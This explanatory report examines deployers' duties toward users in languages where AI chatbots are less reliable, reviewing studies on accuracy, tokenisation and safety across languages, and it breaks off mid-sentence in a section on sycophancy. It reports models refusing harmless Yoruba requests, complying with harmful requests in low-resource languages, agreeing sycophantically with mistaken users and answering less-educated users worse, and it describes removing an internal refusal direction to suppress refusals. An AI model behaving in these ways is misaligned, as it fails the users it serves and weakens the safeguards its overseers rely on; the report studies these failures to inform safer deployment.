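# What AI deployers owe users in languages where models are less reliable

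## What is a deployer, and what is a language gap?

Chatbots built on large language models, which learn from large amounts of text, can hold a conversation in dozens of languages, but not equally well in all of them. A question about a medicine may get a correct answer in English and a vague or wrong one in a language with less text online, and safeguards that work in English sometimes work less well in other languages. Organisations usually offer the same product in every language. What they owe the people who get worse results is partly an engineering question and partly an ethical and legal one. Hospitals, courts and public agencies have faced an older form of this question for decades when deciding who would interpret for people who spoke another language.

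An imaginary network of clinics in the United States offers patients a chatbot that books appointments and answers questions about medicines in English, Spanish and Yoruba. Yoruba is a West African language with about 42 million speakers, according to *INJONGO* (Yu, Alabi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of test sentences in 16 African languages. One patient writes in Yoruba that she has taken her tuberculosis tablets for two months, feels well, and would like to stop. The standard course lasts six months. She also wants to move her Thursday appointment to the following week.

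The clinics are invented, but the product is realistic. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing arm, sells health systems an AI agent that talks with patients who want to book, move or cancel an appointment. In July 2026, its patient-facing features worked only in English, according to AWS's *Amazon Connect Health FAQs*. Pennic (2026) reported in *AWS Expands Amazon Connect Health with Agentic AI for 24/7 Patient Access* that appointment booking and prescription refills were generally available by November.

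### Developer and deployer

The developer is the company that trains the underlying model. The deployer is the organisation that uses an AI system with the public or its own clients, here the clinic network. One company can be both. OpenAI, for example, trains the models behind ChatGPT and also runs ChatGPT, so a patient who asks ChatGPT directly is using a system whose deployer is also its developer.

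European law makes nearly the same distinction. Under the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a deployer is any body "using an AI system under its authority", except for private use. Its counterpart is the "provider", a wider term than developer because it includes a body that has someone else develop a system and then puts it into service under its own name. A clinic network that commissions a chatbot and brands it as its own might therefore be both provider and deployer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies the wording about having a system developed as a boundary that needs careful reading.

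The developer decides what text goes into training, how much safety work to do in each language, and which tests to run and publish. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a guide for customers who build on its Claude models, shows what a deployer can expect to receive. It lists scores for four models of different price and power on Global-MMLU, an exam-style test of knowledge, in 14 languages besides English. Each score is a percentage of the same model's English score. Anthropic leaves most other work to deployers. It tells them to test the languages that matter to them, to state the reply language in the system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions to the model), and to weigh quality across languages against cost and speed when choosing a model.

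The clinic network cannot retrain a model, but it can buy a different one. In Anthropic's table, Spanish falls from 99.8% of the English score with the strongest model to 98.1% with the weakest, while Yoruba falls from 98.5% to 87.0%. Switching to a weaker model to save money would barely affect the clinic's Spanish-speaking patients but would make the chatbot considerably worse for its Yoruba-speaking patients. The deployer also decides which languages the menu offers and whether a Yoruba-speaking nurse is available when the chatbot can't help.

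Often a supplier stands between the two and holds some of the controls. AWS builds its agent to pass medical emergencies, requests for a human and complicated cases to staff, and lets each health system add its own rules for when that happens. But AWS, not the health systems, limited the patient-facing features to English. A clinic that bought the product in July would still have had to serve its Yoruba-speaking callers some other way.

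### Three ways in which service can be worse

A language gap is the difference in accuracy or safety between English and another language when the model and the task are the same. If the clinic ran an expensive model in English and a cheap one in Yoruba, comparing the two chatbots would mix up the effect of the language with the effect of the model.

How one expresses the gap also matters. Suppose the weakest model in Anthropic's table answers 90 of 100 questions correctly in English. At 87% of that score, it answers about 78 correctly in Yoruba. One can describe this same result as a ratio of 87%, a gap of 12 points, or a rise in wrong answers from 10 to 22 in a hundred. A patient has most reason to care about the rise in wrong answers.

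The patient with the tuberculosis tablets could be badly served in several ways. The most obvious is **wrong or missing content**. The chatbot might tell her that two months is enough, or tell her to carry on but leave out something she needs to know. In *AI Chatbots as a source of Ramadan medication management advice*, Alomair, Alsuwayq and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot 23 patient questions about diabetes medicines during the Ramadan fast, twice each in English and in Arabic, and marked the answers against an international guideline. Harmful or contradictory advice appeared in 19 of 138 Arabic answers and 11 of 138 English ones, a difference too small to rule out chance. ChatGPT followed the guideline more often in Arabic than in English, so the gap need not favour English. Some answers had the dose and timing right but left out when to check blood sugar or when to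 break the fast, omissions that a patient would find harder to spot than an error.

A second kind of failure is **weaker protective behaviour**. Protective behaviour means resisting a leading question, referring an emergency to a human, or declining a dangerous request. A chatbot may state the length of the treatment correctly when asked outright, yet go along with a patient who plainly hopes to stop. *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (Oladimeji, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) compares answers to matched health questions in English and Hausa, a major language of northern Nigeria. One question was almost exactly our patient's. Another described a child with malaria who could no longer drink, where the right answer is to seek care at once. On a scale from 2 for a correct answer to -1 for a harmful one, five small models that can run on an ordinary computer averaged 1.57 in English and -0.03 in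 Hausa. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable on the market, fell only from 2.00 to 1.75. The study is small, at 128 answers, and its averages combine the emergencies and leading questions with plain factual ones, so they do not separate protection from knowledge. They do show how much the results depend on the choice of model.

The two Hausa speakers who graded those answers disagreed about harm in 22 cases, nearly all of them garbled or evasive replies to an emergency. One grader recorded no harm because the replies contained no dangerous advice. The other recorded harm because a parent with a very sick child had asked for help and got none. Oladimeji and colleagues adopted the second view for emergencies. It is also the better view for a clinic, since a chatbot can fail a patient without telling her anything false.

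The remaining failure is **poorer understanding of what the user said**, which can spoil the booking even if the medical answer is perfect. The system must recognise the intent (she wants to move an appointment, not make a new one) and fill the slots, which are details such as the day. Yu and colleagues measured both. GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, recognised the intent in 80.9% of English sentences and 77.0% of Yoruba ones. For slots it scored 55.4 in English and 42.4 in Yoruba, on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken details. Llama 3.3 70B, a model that anyone could download, matched GPT-4o on English intents but fell to 41.4% in Yoruba. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures illustrate the problem but are a poor guide to its present size. They show that a system can recognise the request and still get the day wrong, and the patient may not find out until she arrives.

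Sometimes the failure is at least visible, because the model answers in the wrong language. Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026), in *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, prompted GPT-4o in many African languages and used software to identify the language of each reply. The model often replied in English to prompts in Fon, Tigrinya, Oromo and several other languages. In the Hausa study, one small model answered a substantial minority of questions in Swahili, an unrelated language from the other side of the continent.

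A deployer has reason to distinguish these failures, because a test for one can miss the others. Exam scores like Anthropic's measure content. A deployer can't tell from them whether the chatbot will send a Yoruba speaker with chest pain to a nurse, or move the right appointment.

### Low-resource languages

A low-resource language is one with little digital text for training and testing models, however many people speak it. Researchers commonly class Yoruba as low-resource, though it has far more speakers than Finnish. Azime and colleagues looked at FineWeb2, a collection of over four billion web documents in languages other than English. Russian accounts for 13.3% of it, and all African languages together for less than 0.5%.

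The number of speakers is a poor guide to how well technology supports a language. Quechua, in South America, has millions of speakers but few of the materials that language technology needs. Cherokee has about 2,000 speakers but better digital support than Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, which has about 50,000. Both examples come from *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (Nigatu et al., 2024), which reviewed 150 research papers and found no agreed meaning of "low-resource". Some papers used it to mean a lack of text, others a lack of software tools, trained specialists or money, and others speakers' limited say in what gets built for them.

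There is also no agreed threshold for calling a language low-resource. *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models* (2024) uses a cutoff of 0.1% of online content but acknowledges that no universal one exists. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) objects to applying the label to Bengali, which has 228 million speakers, and would not apply it even to Finnish, which has five million. It advises researchers who lack data for a large language to collect some, which is a fair reply to anyone who treats scarcity as unavoidable.

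"Low-resource" describes how much text is available in a language, not how well a particular model performs in it. Performance does tend to be worse where text is scarce. Across 14 African languages, Azime and colleagues found that GPT-4o generally did better where there was more web text, though they warn against relying on so few data points. But the strongest model in Anthropic's table scores nearly as well in Yoruba as in English, and the frontier model in the Hausa study gave mostly correct answers. The label therefore gives a deployer reason to test a model, but doesn't show how well the model will do.

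It also affects how easy testing is. Azime and colleagues place Yoruba among the 15 African languages most ready to be included in AI safety tests, and Wolof and Tigrinya in a group that needs more work first. If the clinic network added Tigrinya to its menu, it would have fewer resources for testing and would find no figure for Tigrinya in Anthropic's table.

### Patients, interpreters and the hospital precedent

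American law and medicine describe many of the people affected by this problem as having limited English proficiency, or LEP. The federal health rule, as quoted in the American Translators Association's *Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and Language Access*, applies the term to someone who communicates mainly in another language and has limited ability to read, write, speak or understand English. A person may be limited in only some of these, so our patient might chat comfortably in English with the receptionist and still need Yoruba to read about her tablets. *What is Required Under Title VI and Section 1557* (Youdelman and de Kervor, 2025) puts the number of people with LEP in the United States at over 25.6 million. LEP describes a person's English, not whether their own language is "low-resource", so a Spanish speaker can have LEP even though Spanish has abundant digital text.

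An interpreter translates speech, while a translator works with text. A qualified interpreter or translator is proficient in both languages, accurate and impartial, and knows the specialist vocabulary. An ad hoc interpreter is someone who interprets without training, typically a relative or a bilingual employee.

Hospitals are the closest precedent because they also serve people who cannot easily check what they are told. When an interpreter drops half a sentence, the patient misses part of what the doctor said without the doctor knowing. A clinic's chatbot creates the same problem, because a Yoruba speaker never sees the answer an English speaker would have got, and the manager who reviews the transcripts probably cannot read them. The subject matter also overlaps, since Youdelman and de Kervor list scheduling appointments and obtaining prescription medication among the activities that US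 language-access law already covers.

The comparison is weak at one important point, because an interpreter conveys another person's words while a chatbot composes its own. The US standard for interpreters is that they work "without changes, omissions, or additions", which makes sense only if there is an original to be faithful to. When the chatbot answers directly in Yoruba, there is no original, so the answer has to be judged against something outside the conversation, as Alomair and colleagues and Oladimeji and colleagues did with treatment guidelines. There may also be no doctor present to notice a puzzled look and try again.

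A bilingual nurse who speaks to patients directly is in some ways a better comparison. US rules treat such staff as a separate category and require them to be proficient in both languages, including specialist terms. But a nurse already has clinical training, so the rules for bilingual staff need only cover language. With a chatbot, the deployer has to establish that it is competent in both medicine and Yoruba.

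How far the comparison with interpreters holds depends partly on how the system is designed. *MATRI* (2026) describes a maternal-health chatbot for users in India that sends high-risk questions to answers written in advance by experts. If the clinic did the same, a qualified translator could translate each answer into Yoruba once, and the ordinary standard of fidelity would apply again.

The precedent is also more specific to the United States than it looks. *Multilingualism in mental health care* cites an index in which only 10 of 56 countries provide qualified interpreters free to patients who need them. In the other countries, a deployer could fairly point out that the human service it is measured against often does not exist.

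Three candidate duties for deployers follow from this background. Under a disclosure duty, the clinic would tell patients, in their own language, where the chatbot is less reliable than in English. Under a parity testing duty, it would check whether the chatbot does as well in Spanish and Yoruba as in English, within a stated margin. Under a duty to limit capabilities, it would restrict what the chatbot does in a language where it falls short. These limits could range from having a person review the chatbot's answers about medicines to letting it only book appointments.

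## How much less accurate are current models in some languages?

What these duties would require of the clinic network depends on the size of the language gap, which differs between languages and between models. Anthropic's scores on Global-MMLU, a multiple-choice test, show both kinds of variation. Each score is a percentage of the same model's score in English.

| Model | Spanish | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili | Yoruba |
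|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 99.2% | 98.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3% | 99.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 99.0% | 98.3% | 97.2% | 96.9% | 93.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98.1% | 96.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

With Fable, the strongest of the four models, all 14 languages that Anthropic compares with English fall within 1.3 points of one another. With Haiku, the weakest, they span 11 points, and most of that range is the drop from Swahili to Yoruba. How well Claude works for a clinic in Yoruba therefore depends on which model the clinic uses.

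### From percentages to wrong answers

If a model answers a share *a* of the English questions correctly, and its score in another language is *r* times that, its error rate there is 1 − *r* × *a*. Anthropic's table gives *r* but not *a*, so the English scores here are assumptions.

If Haiku scores 90% in English, as assumed earlier, its error rate rises from 10% in English to 21.7% in Yoruba. If Fable, a stronger model, scores 95% in English, its error rate rises from 5% to about 6.4%. On the same assumptions, the error rates in Spanish would be 11.7% for Haiku and 5.2% for Fable.

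If Haiku's English score were anywhere between 85% and 95%, Yoruba speakers would still get 11 or 12 more wrong answers per hundred questions than English speakers, but the ratio between the two error rates would range from 1.7 to 3.5. A claim that Haiku makes "twice as many mistakes" in Yoruba therefore depends heavily on the assumed English score.

The test conditions also matter. Anthropic ran every model at its maximum effort setting, which lets the model reason at length before it answers. A clinic might choose a lower setting to save time and money, which could hurt patients more in some languages than in others. In *Benchmarking and Adapting LLMs for English–Swedish Medical Question Answering*, Molavi, Su and colleagues (2026) gave models the same medical exam questions in both languages. Smaller models scored up to 12.4 percentage points lower in Swedish than in English when they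 answered directly, but at most 2.7 points lower when they reasoned first.

Anthropic also excluded questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model left unanswered. These made up to 1.7% of the questions behind any one score, slightly more than Fable's entire shortfall in Yoruba. In the worst case, 1.7% of the Yoruba questions were excluded and none of the English ones. A patient would count those exclusions as failures, which would raise Fable's assumed error rate in Yoruba from 6.4% to 8.0%.

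Finally, answering multiple-choice questions is a different task from advising a patient. The model does not have to write in Yoruba, decide what to leave out, or detect a false premise in the question. The test also does not cover speech, so a clinic that answers the telephone with a voice system cannot use the results to judge how well that system recognizes spoken Yoruba.

### Where the gap comes from

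A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text across an enormous collection, most of it in English. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that English sources supplied over 92% of the collection for GPT-3, a 2020 model from OpenAI. A model trained on thousands of English descriptions of tuberculosis treatment and only a few in Yoruba has had less chance to learn the Yoruba medical terms, or the many ways a patient might ask about them.

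Experiments that change the training data support this explanation. Yang and colleagues trained small models on medical material in 12 languages, and these models performed nearly 40% better on average than comparable ones. The largest gains, more than threefold, came in low-resource languages. Molavi and colleagues added Swedish questions with worked solutions to a small model's training. This improved its accuracy in both Swedish and English and brought the two close together.

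Another possible cause is **tokenisation**, the step that cuts a text into units called tokens before the model processes it. The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of letter sequences that were common in a sample of text. A frequent English word is usually a single token, but a word from a language that was rare in the sample is split into several, and the model has to work out its meaning from the pieces.

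In *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, Roy, Roy and Patel (2026) divided the number of tokens in a translated text by the number in the English original. With GPT-4o's tokeniser, the ratio was 1.44 for Arabic, 1.72 for Hindi and 2.37 for Yoruba, the highest of the five languages they tried. Yoruba uses the Latin alphabet, but the tokeniser's vocabulary may poorly represent its tone marks and the dots under some letters. *Tokenization Disparities as Infrastructure Bias* (2025), which covers more than 200 languages, reports that languages with non-Latin scripts or complex word forms often need three to five times as many tokens as English.

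Deployers usually pay by the token, so the same message costs over twice as much to process in Yoruba as in English. The extra cost is small, though. Roy and colleagues put it at 18 cents for GPT-4o to read a thousand short Yoruba texts at its May 2026 price. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once. Because Yoruba needs 2.37 times as many tokens as English, a limit of 128,000 tokens holds only as much Yoruba as would fill about 54,000 tokens in English, so a long conversation reaches the limit sooner. Roy and colleagues measured this ratio on 120 pieces of programming help machine-translated into Yoruba, so it may differ for medical conversations.

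Tokenisation clearly explains part of the cost of serving Yoruba speakers, but it is harder to establish whether it also makes answers less accurate. *The Token Tax* (Lundin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared tokens per word with scores on a multiple-choice test in 16 African languages, for ten models and five school and university subjects. Accuracy fell as tokens per word rose in all 50 combinations of model and subject. The relationship was statistically significant in 24 of them, and in 12 after correcting for the number of tests. But a language with little training text tends to get both a poor tokeniser and a poorly trained model, and the study did not separate the two effects.

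The remaining cause is **knowledge that does not transfer** between languages, so a model can answer a question in English and fail on the same question in another language. In the same study, Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that anyone could download, answered 97% of economics questions correctly in English, which shows it had the knowledge, but only 40.5% on average in the African languages. In elementary mathematics, where numerals look much the same in every language, its score fell only from 85% to 68.9%. These scores cannot show whether the model misread the questions or understood them and failed to retrieve the answers.

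A deployer can sometimes work around the problem by giving the model relevant documents. *Effects of Cross-lingual Evidence in Multilingual Medical Question Answering* (2026) tested this with medical questions in six languages, including Basque and Kazakh. For the low-resource languages, documents in both English and the language of the question worked best, and could make up for the limited training data. The clinic could do something similar with its own leaflets if it had good Yoruba versions.

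A model that answers in the patient's language may still reason in another. In *HealMed*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) examined the visible reasoning of HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model. It reasoned in Chinese about Chinese questions, but in English about Thai questions in all seven cases where its reasoning was visible. They suggest that this depends partly on how much of each language was in the training data.

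### Accuracy on medical questions

Chen and colleagues designed HealMed mainly to compare medical accuracy across languages without bad translations distorting the result. They machine-translated 1,000 English items into eight languages and had two bilingual medical experts check and correct every translation. They then tested 14 models on answering exam questions and judging whether one clinical statement follows from another.

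The five commercial models that they tested answered 300 exam questions in each language, judging by the steps in the published percentages. Turned back into counts, the wrong answers were:

| Model | English | Spanish | Swahili | Zulu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 30 | 40 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 29 | 25 | 35 | 46 |
| o4-mini | 30 | 29 | 43 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 37 | 36 | 45 | 81 |
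| GPT-5.4 | 40 | 35 | 40 | 56 |

Differences of a few answers mean little in a set this size. The models do about as well in Spanish as in English, but every model does markedly worse in Zulu. Claude Opus 4.8 made the fewest mistakes in English but the second most in Zulu, so a clinic with Zulu-speaking patients could choose the wrong model if it looked only at English scores.

The other nine models, which anyone can download, did much worse. Chen and colleagues compared average accuracy in six higher-resource languages with accuracy in Thai, Swahili and Zulu. The gap was 1.9 to 5.5 percentage points for the commercial models and as much as 26.8 for the others. Overall accuracy predicted this gap poorly. Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B both averaged about 65% across all nine languages, but their gaps were 26.8 and 9.7 points. The three medical models still had gaps of 13.6 to 20.8 points.

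The "low-resource" label was also only a rough guide to accuracy. Averaged over all 14 models, accuracy in Thai was 5.9 points lower than in English, about the same gap as for Japanese and Chinese. The gap was 15.4 points for Swahili and 28.9 for Zulu. Some of the worst Zulu scores are probably that low because the models failed to give any usable answer. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-32B chose the right option only 1.3% of the time on one set, far below chance.

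Chen and colleagues also asked ten of the models open-ended questions, which are closer to what a patient would type. Another AI model graded the answers from 1 to 5 for qualities such as completeness and safety. All eight downloadable models did worse in the lower-resource languages than in the others, while GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash did equally well in both. Across the ten models, 10.3% of answers scored below 3 in English, compared with 47.2% in Swahili and 59.7% in Zulu. The most common fault was wrong or misleading medical terms, which affected half the Swahili answers and nearly two-thirds of the Zulu ones.

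These grades are less trustworthy than the exam results. Chen and colleagues compared the AI grader with medical experts in three languages. The grader and the experts agreed closely in Thai, less well in Chinese and hardly at all in Japanese, where the grader was much harsher. The researchers did not compare them in Swahili or Zulu, the languages with the worst grades.

HealMed does not cover Yoruba, but a larger comparison by Yang and colleagues does. It tested 56 models on medical questions in 12 languages, and nearly all of them did markedly worse in Yoruba, Swahili, Wolof and Zulu. The disadvantage persisted in a small check that used 30 open-ended health questions and included Yoruba. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier, so for a deployer now, the finding that models do worse in these languages is more useful than the size of the gap.

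Gaps also appear between languages with plenty of text, though they are smaller. *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 180 short patient cases, written in French and translated into English. The models had to give a diagnosis with reasons, and two physicians marked each answer out of 18. Four models did better in English, by 0.37 to 0.91 points, and the fifth, OpenAI's o3, did equally well in both. The marks lost in French were mostly for reasoning, such as failing to mention other possible diagnoses, and only one model was clearly less accurate in its final diagnosis. The weaker reasoning is a loss for a doctor who checks it, but it might never affect a patient who reads only the diagnosis.

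### How far to trust a translated test

Most of these tests were written in one language and translated into the others, which can create a gap in scores or hide one. When Chen and colleagues compared the experts' versions with the raw machine translations, scores differed by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu and 4.9 in Thai, with some higher and some lower. Those differences are about as large as the whole gap for the commercial models. Some of the difference is probably chance, since the reviewers changed only about 1% of the words in Zulu. For a deployer, a gap of two or three points on a machine-translated test is therefore weak evidence that a model is less accurate in that language.

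The original language of the questions matters too. Yang and colleagues found that most languages trailed English clearly on tests first written in English, but differences among the higher-resource languages were notably smaller on tests first written in Spanish. Part of English's usual lead may therefore come from the tests having been written in English. The low-resource languages trailed on both sets of tests, so the original language cannot explain their gap.

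The answer key can also be wrong for the people using it. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (Bui, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) points out that correct medical advice sometimes differs by country. For example, American and German-speaking doctors use different tools to decide who needs treatment for osteoporosis. The paper also describes a health chatbot for women in India that lost marks because its dietary advice did not match a list of fish sold in the United States. This is a minor worry for the clinic network, whose Yoruba-speaking patients live in the United States and are covered by American guidelines, but a deployer in Lagos would need a different key.

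### When English is not the best language

Models are not always most accurate in English. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) tested three models and native speakers in 12 languages, and none of the models scored highest in English. They took 40 short English puzzles from an earlier study, which need careful reading but no outside knowledge, and adapted them into the other 11 languages. In one puzzle, John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary, and the question is whether Mary deceived Lucy.

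GPT-4o got 94% right in Spanish and 92% in Catalan, which has far fewer speakers than English, but only 82% in English. DeepSeek-V3 got 93% in Italian and 75% in English. Grok-3 did equally well in English, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Dutch. All three models did worst in Japanese, at 51% to 59%, although it is a major language with abundant text. Native Japanese speakers got 98%.

Moskvina and colleagues suspect that tokenisers suit some languages better than others, but they did not test this. The puzzles use a narrow range of sentence types and one-word answers, and the models are no longer the newest. The results therefore do not overturn the medical evidence, which concerns knowledge as well as reading. But given these results, the clinic cannot assume that its Spanish-speaking patients get the worse service, and its English-speaking patients would be the ones with a complaint if the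 chatbot misread instructions more often in English.

### Users who write in imperfect English

Some patients will get round the gap by writing in English, even if their English is limited, but they may then get less accurate answers because they seem to be non-native speakers. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, AAAI 2026) tested for this effect in three 2024-era models: GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and the small Llama 3 8B.

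One study put a short biography in front of each multiple-choice question. One biography introduced Alexei, from a Russian village, who had little schooling and wrote broken English. On 817 questions about common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude and Llama were all less accurate when the biography described a non-native speaker than when there was no biography. On 1,000 science questions, the evidence of a drop was weaker for Claude and Llama, and GPT-4 showed no clear drop.

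Accuracy fell most for users with both limited English and little education. In a related comparison by country, Claude answered 95.6% of the science questions correctly with no biography and 94.8% for a highly educated Iranian. It answered 69.3% correctly for an Iranian with little education, compared with 91.7% for an American with little education. Claude scored lower for less educated foreigners partly because it declined to answer some questions, which counted against it.

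Only the biography contained imperfect English, and the questions were in ordinary English. The experiment therefore shows that those models answered differently depending on who seemed to be asking, but it didn't test how they would handle a badly worded question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also acknowledge that the biographies, most of them written by an AI model, were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect.

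In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real requests for writing help from Chinese into English at several levels of fluency and gave them to 34 downloadable models. Another model rated the answers on a five-point scale. Less fluent requests got worse answers, though the models rarely copied the spelling or grammar mistakes. Each one-point improvement in an aspect of fluency, on a four-point scale, went with a rating 0.04 to 0.14 points higher. A tenfold increase in model size went with a gain of about 0.21 points.

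Any one weakness therefore has a modest effect, though a user with several would lose more. Content, meaning how fully the user developed the request, was among the aspects with the greatest influence. A patient who leaves out how long she has been taking her tablets gives any adviser less information, so part of this penalty would remain even if a model handled imperfect English perfectly. A chatbot could reduce it by asking a follow-up question, but Zhou and colleagues tested only the first reply.

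## Do a model's protections hold in every language?

Developers teach models protective behaviour, such as contradicting the patient who hopes to stop her tablets, mainly in a late stage of training called safety alignment. They often do this by having people rate a model's answers. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026), a review of 50 studies, reports that developers designed most of these methods for English and a few other well-resourced languages. Earlier research had generally found that models refused harmful requests less reliably in low-resource languages.

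### Two results about refusals

Refusal is the easiest protection to measure. It matters to ordinary users because someone in crisis may ask for information that would help her hurt herself. The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict on how reliably models refuse harmful requests outside English.

In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 16 commercial models, mostly their makers' smaller and cheaper ones, on 315 requests in ten languages. They varied how random the output was, which gave 61 configurations, and made every request ten times in each configuration, for a total of 1.9 million responses. Another model, GPT-5.2, judged whether each response was safe.

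The share of unsafe answers was highest in English for 22 configurations: all 16 of xAI's Grok, all four of DeepSeek and two of the five of Claude. Grok's answers were unsafe 22.0% of the time in English and 12.3% in Bengali. GPT models fitted the older pattern and often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Configurations of the same model behave much alike, so it is more informative to count models, and English was worst for six of the 16 models.

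Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili in four small models that anyone can download. They concluded that safety training in English barely carries over to these languages. However, they calculated how likely each model was to produce a stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or its local equivalent, instead of counting refusals, so their measure would miss a refusal in different words. The probability averaged 3.6% in Hausa and about 0.2% in each of the other three languages.

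Both results can be right. The two studies share only one low-resource language, Swahili, and the small models had no specific safety training in African languages. Commercial models may have had some, though their makers rarely publish the details.

The studies also treat confused answers differently. Zhang and colleagues excluded incoherent or missing replies, which made up 0.7% of the total. They also checked whether Grok seemed safer in other languages because it didn't understand the requests, and found incomprehension in 2.2% of its answers, too little to change the result. Confusion was far more common in the small models. Native speakers who read their output found endless repetition, corrupted Amharic script and, in Twi, stray Bible verses. Garbled output is unlikely to contain a clear apology, so it lowers the measured chance of a refusal, as Oppong and colleagues acknowledge. Confusion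 doesn't explain every failure to refuse, though, since one model complied with a harmful request in fluent Swahili.

Translation errors are a smaller part of the explanation. Native speakers checked 945 of Zhang and colleagues' translated requests and found problems in 11%. In one, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car". Such errors distorted a few individual results, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in how much harder particular requests were in one language than in English.

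The choice of requests seems to matter more. With a second set of requests, English was again the worst language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53, but eight Grok configurations had left that group and eight GPT configurations had joined it. A deployer therefore can't assume that a model will do worse in English on one test because it did on another.

A model that is safe on average in a language can still be unsafe on particular requests. Zhang and colleagues modelled the chance of a safe answer using the model's general safety, an adjustment for that model in that language, the difficulty of the request in English, the general difficulty of the language, and any extra difficulty of that request in that language. In Javanese, this extra difficulty was large enough to make 44% of the requests harder than in English, even after allowing for the language's general difficulty. The share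 was 34% in Swahili and 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. Answers in low-resource languages also varied more between attempts, so whether a user gets a safe one depends more on luck.

Some refusals also protect no one. GPT-5.2 rated 45 of the 315 requests as harmless or mostly harmless. One of them asked how to stop criminals from using the person's credit card, and a model that refused to help would have been counted as safe.

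The gap between languages also varies by product in medical advice. In the Ramadan study by Alomair and colleagues, harmful or contradictory answers rose from 2 of 46 in English to 8 in Arabic for Gemini and from 2 to 6 for Copilot, but fell from 7 to 5 for ChatGPT. These numbers are too small to rank the chatbots, but they give a clinic no reason to expect the same gap from each.

### Why protections fail to carry over

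Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, counted refusals directly, in three small downloadable models and 23 languages. On average the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages but only 43.9% in six low-resource ones. One of the six was Yoruba, and the researchers tested harmless requests as well:

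| Model | Harmful requests refused, high-resource languages | Harmful requests refused, Yoruba | Harmless requests refused, Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 66.6% | 30.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 43.5% | 39.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 20.8% | 9.8% |

Qwen refused harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba at nearly the same rate. It would have given Yoruba speakers little protection and often failed to answer their harmless questions. Some of these refusals may have been confused replies, since the AI judge was more likely to label a reply as a refusal when it wasn't one than to miss a real refusal.

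When a model complies with a harmful request, either it contains no usable signal that the request is harmful, or it contains the signal and still does not refuse. Aziz and colleagues examined the models' internals to find out which was happening.

A model represents a text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists for harmful requests in high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones to get a direction, *v*. They could then score any new request's harmfulness as *s* = *h* · *v*, which measures how far the request's own list, *h*, lies along that direction. When they removed the direction from the models' calculations, refusals of harmful requests fell to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two, so the direction helps to cause refusals.

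In low-resource languages, the scores still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. In most of the 23 languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a harmless one more than 85% of the time. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, so fewer reached the range in which the models normally refuse. Artificially strengthening the signal restored many of the refusals.

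This explanation is incomplete, because some requests still got an answer after the boost. It is also hard to reconcile with the results of Oppong and colleagues, who measured how much of the internal difference between harmful and safe English requests reappears in another language. The share was under 10% for nearly every model and language, with the exception of Swahili in Llama, at 27%. For Swahili in Qwen it was slightly below zero, yet Aziz and colleagues found that harmful Swahili requests still scored higher than harmless ones in the same version of Qwen. The teams used different requests, and Oppong and colleagues defined the direction separating harmful from safe requests using English alone, so the difference in methods may explain the conflict. Neither team examined a large commercial model.

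Even so, the finding suggests one reason exam scores are a poor guide to protection. A clinic can't inspect the inner workings of a commercial model, so it would have to discover such a failure from the model's answers.

Lemofouet and colleagues list other likely causes, including patchy coverage in the original training text and too few ratings of answers by native speakers. They also describe two risks that a deployer might create or overlook. Further training on a new language can weaken a model's safeguards even when the new text is harmless, so a contractor who adapts a model to Yoruba could make it less safe. Mixing languages in one message can also weaken the safeguards, and many people in Africa mix languages in everyday speech.

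Tests translated from English also miss some dangers. The review cites a model that, when asked in Hausa, described toxic local products as safe.

### Agreeing with a mistaken user

A patient with a false belief needs to be corrected, but a sycophantic model tends to agree with users whether or not they are right. In *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure*, Shah, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in six downloadable models and 38 languages, using opinions on 33 topics, from entertainment to substance use.

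The models did not write any replies. For each opinion, the researchers supplied one reply that agreed and one that disagreed or refused, and calculated how probable each was according to the model. They averaged the logarithm of the probability over the tokens in a reply, so that a long reply would not lose merely because of its length. If the agreeing reply scored higher, they counted the model as sycophantic on that item. Over 1.1 million such comparisons, the rates were:

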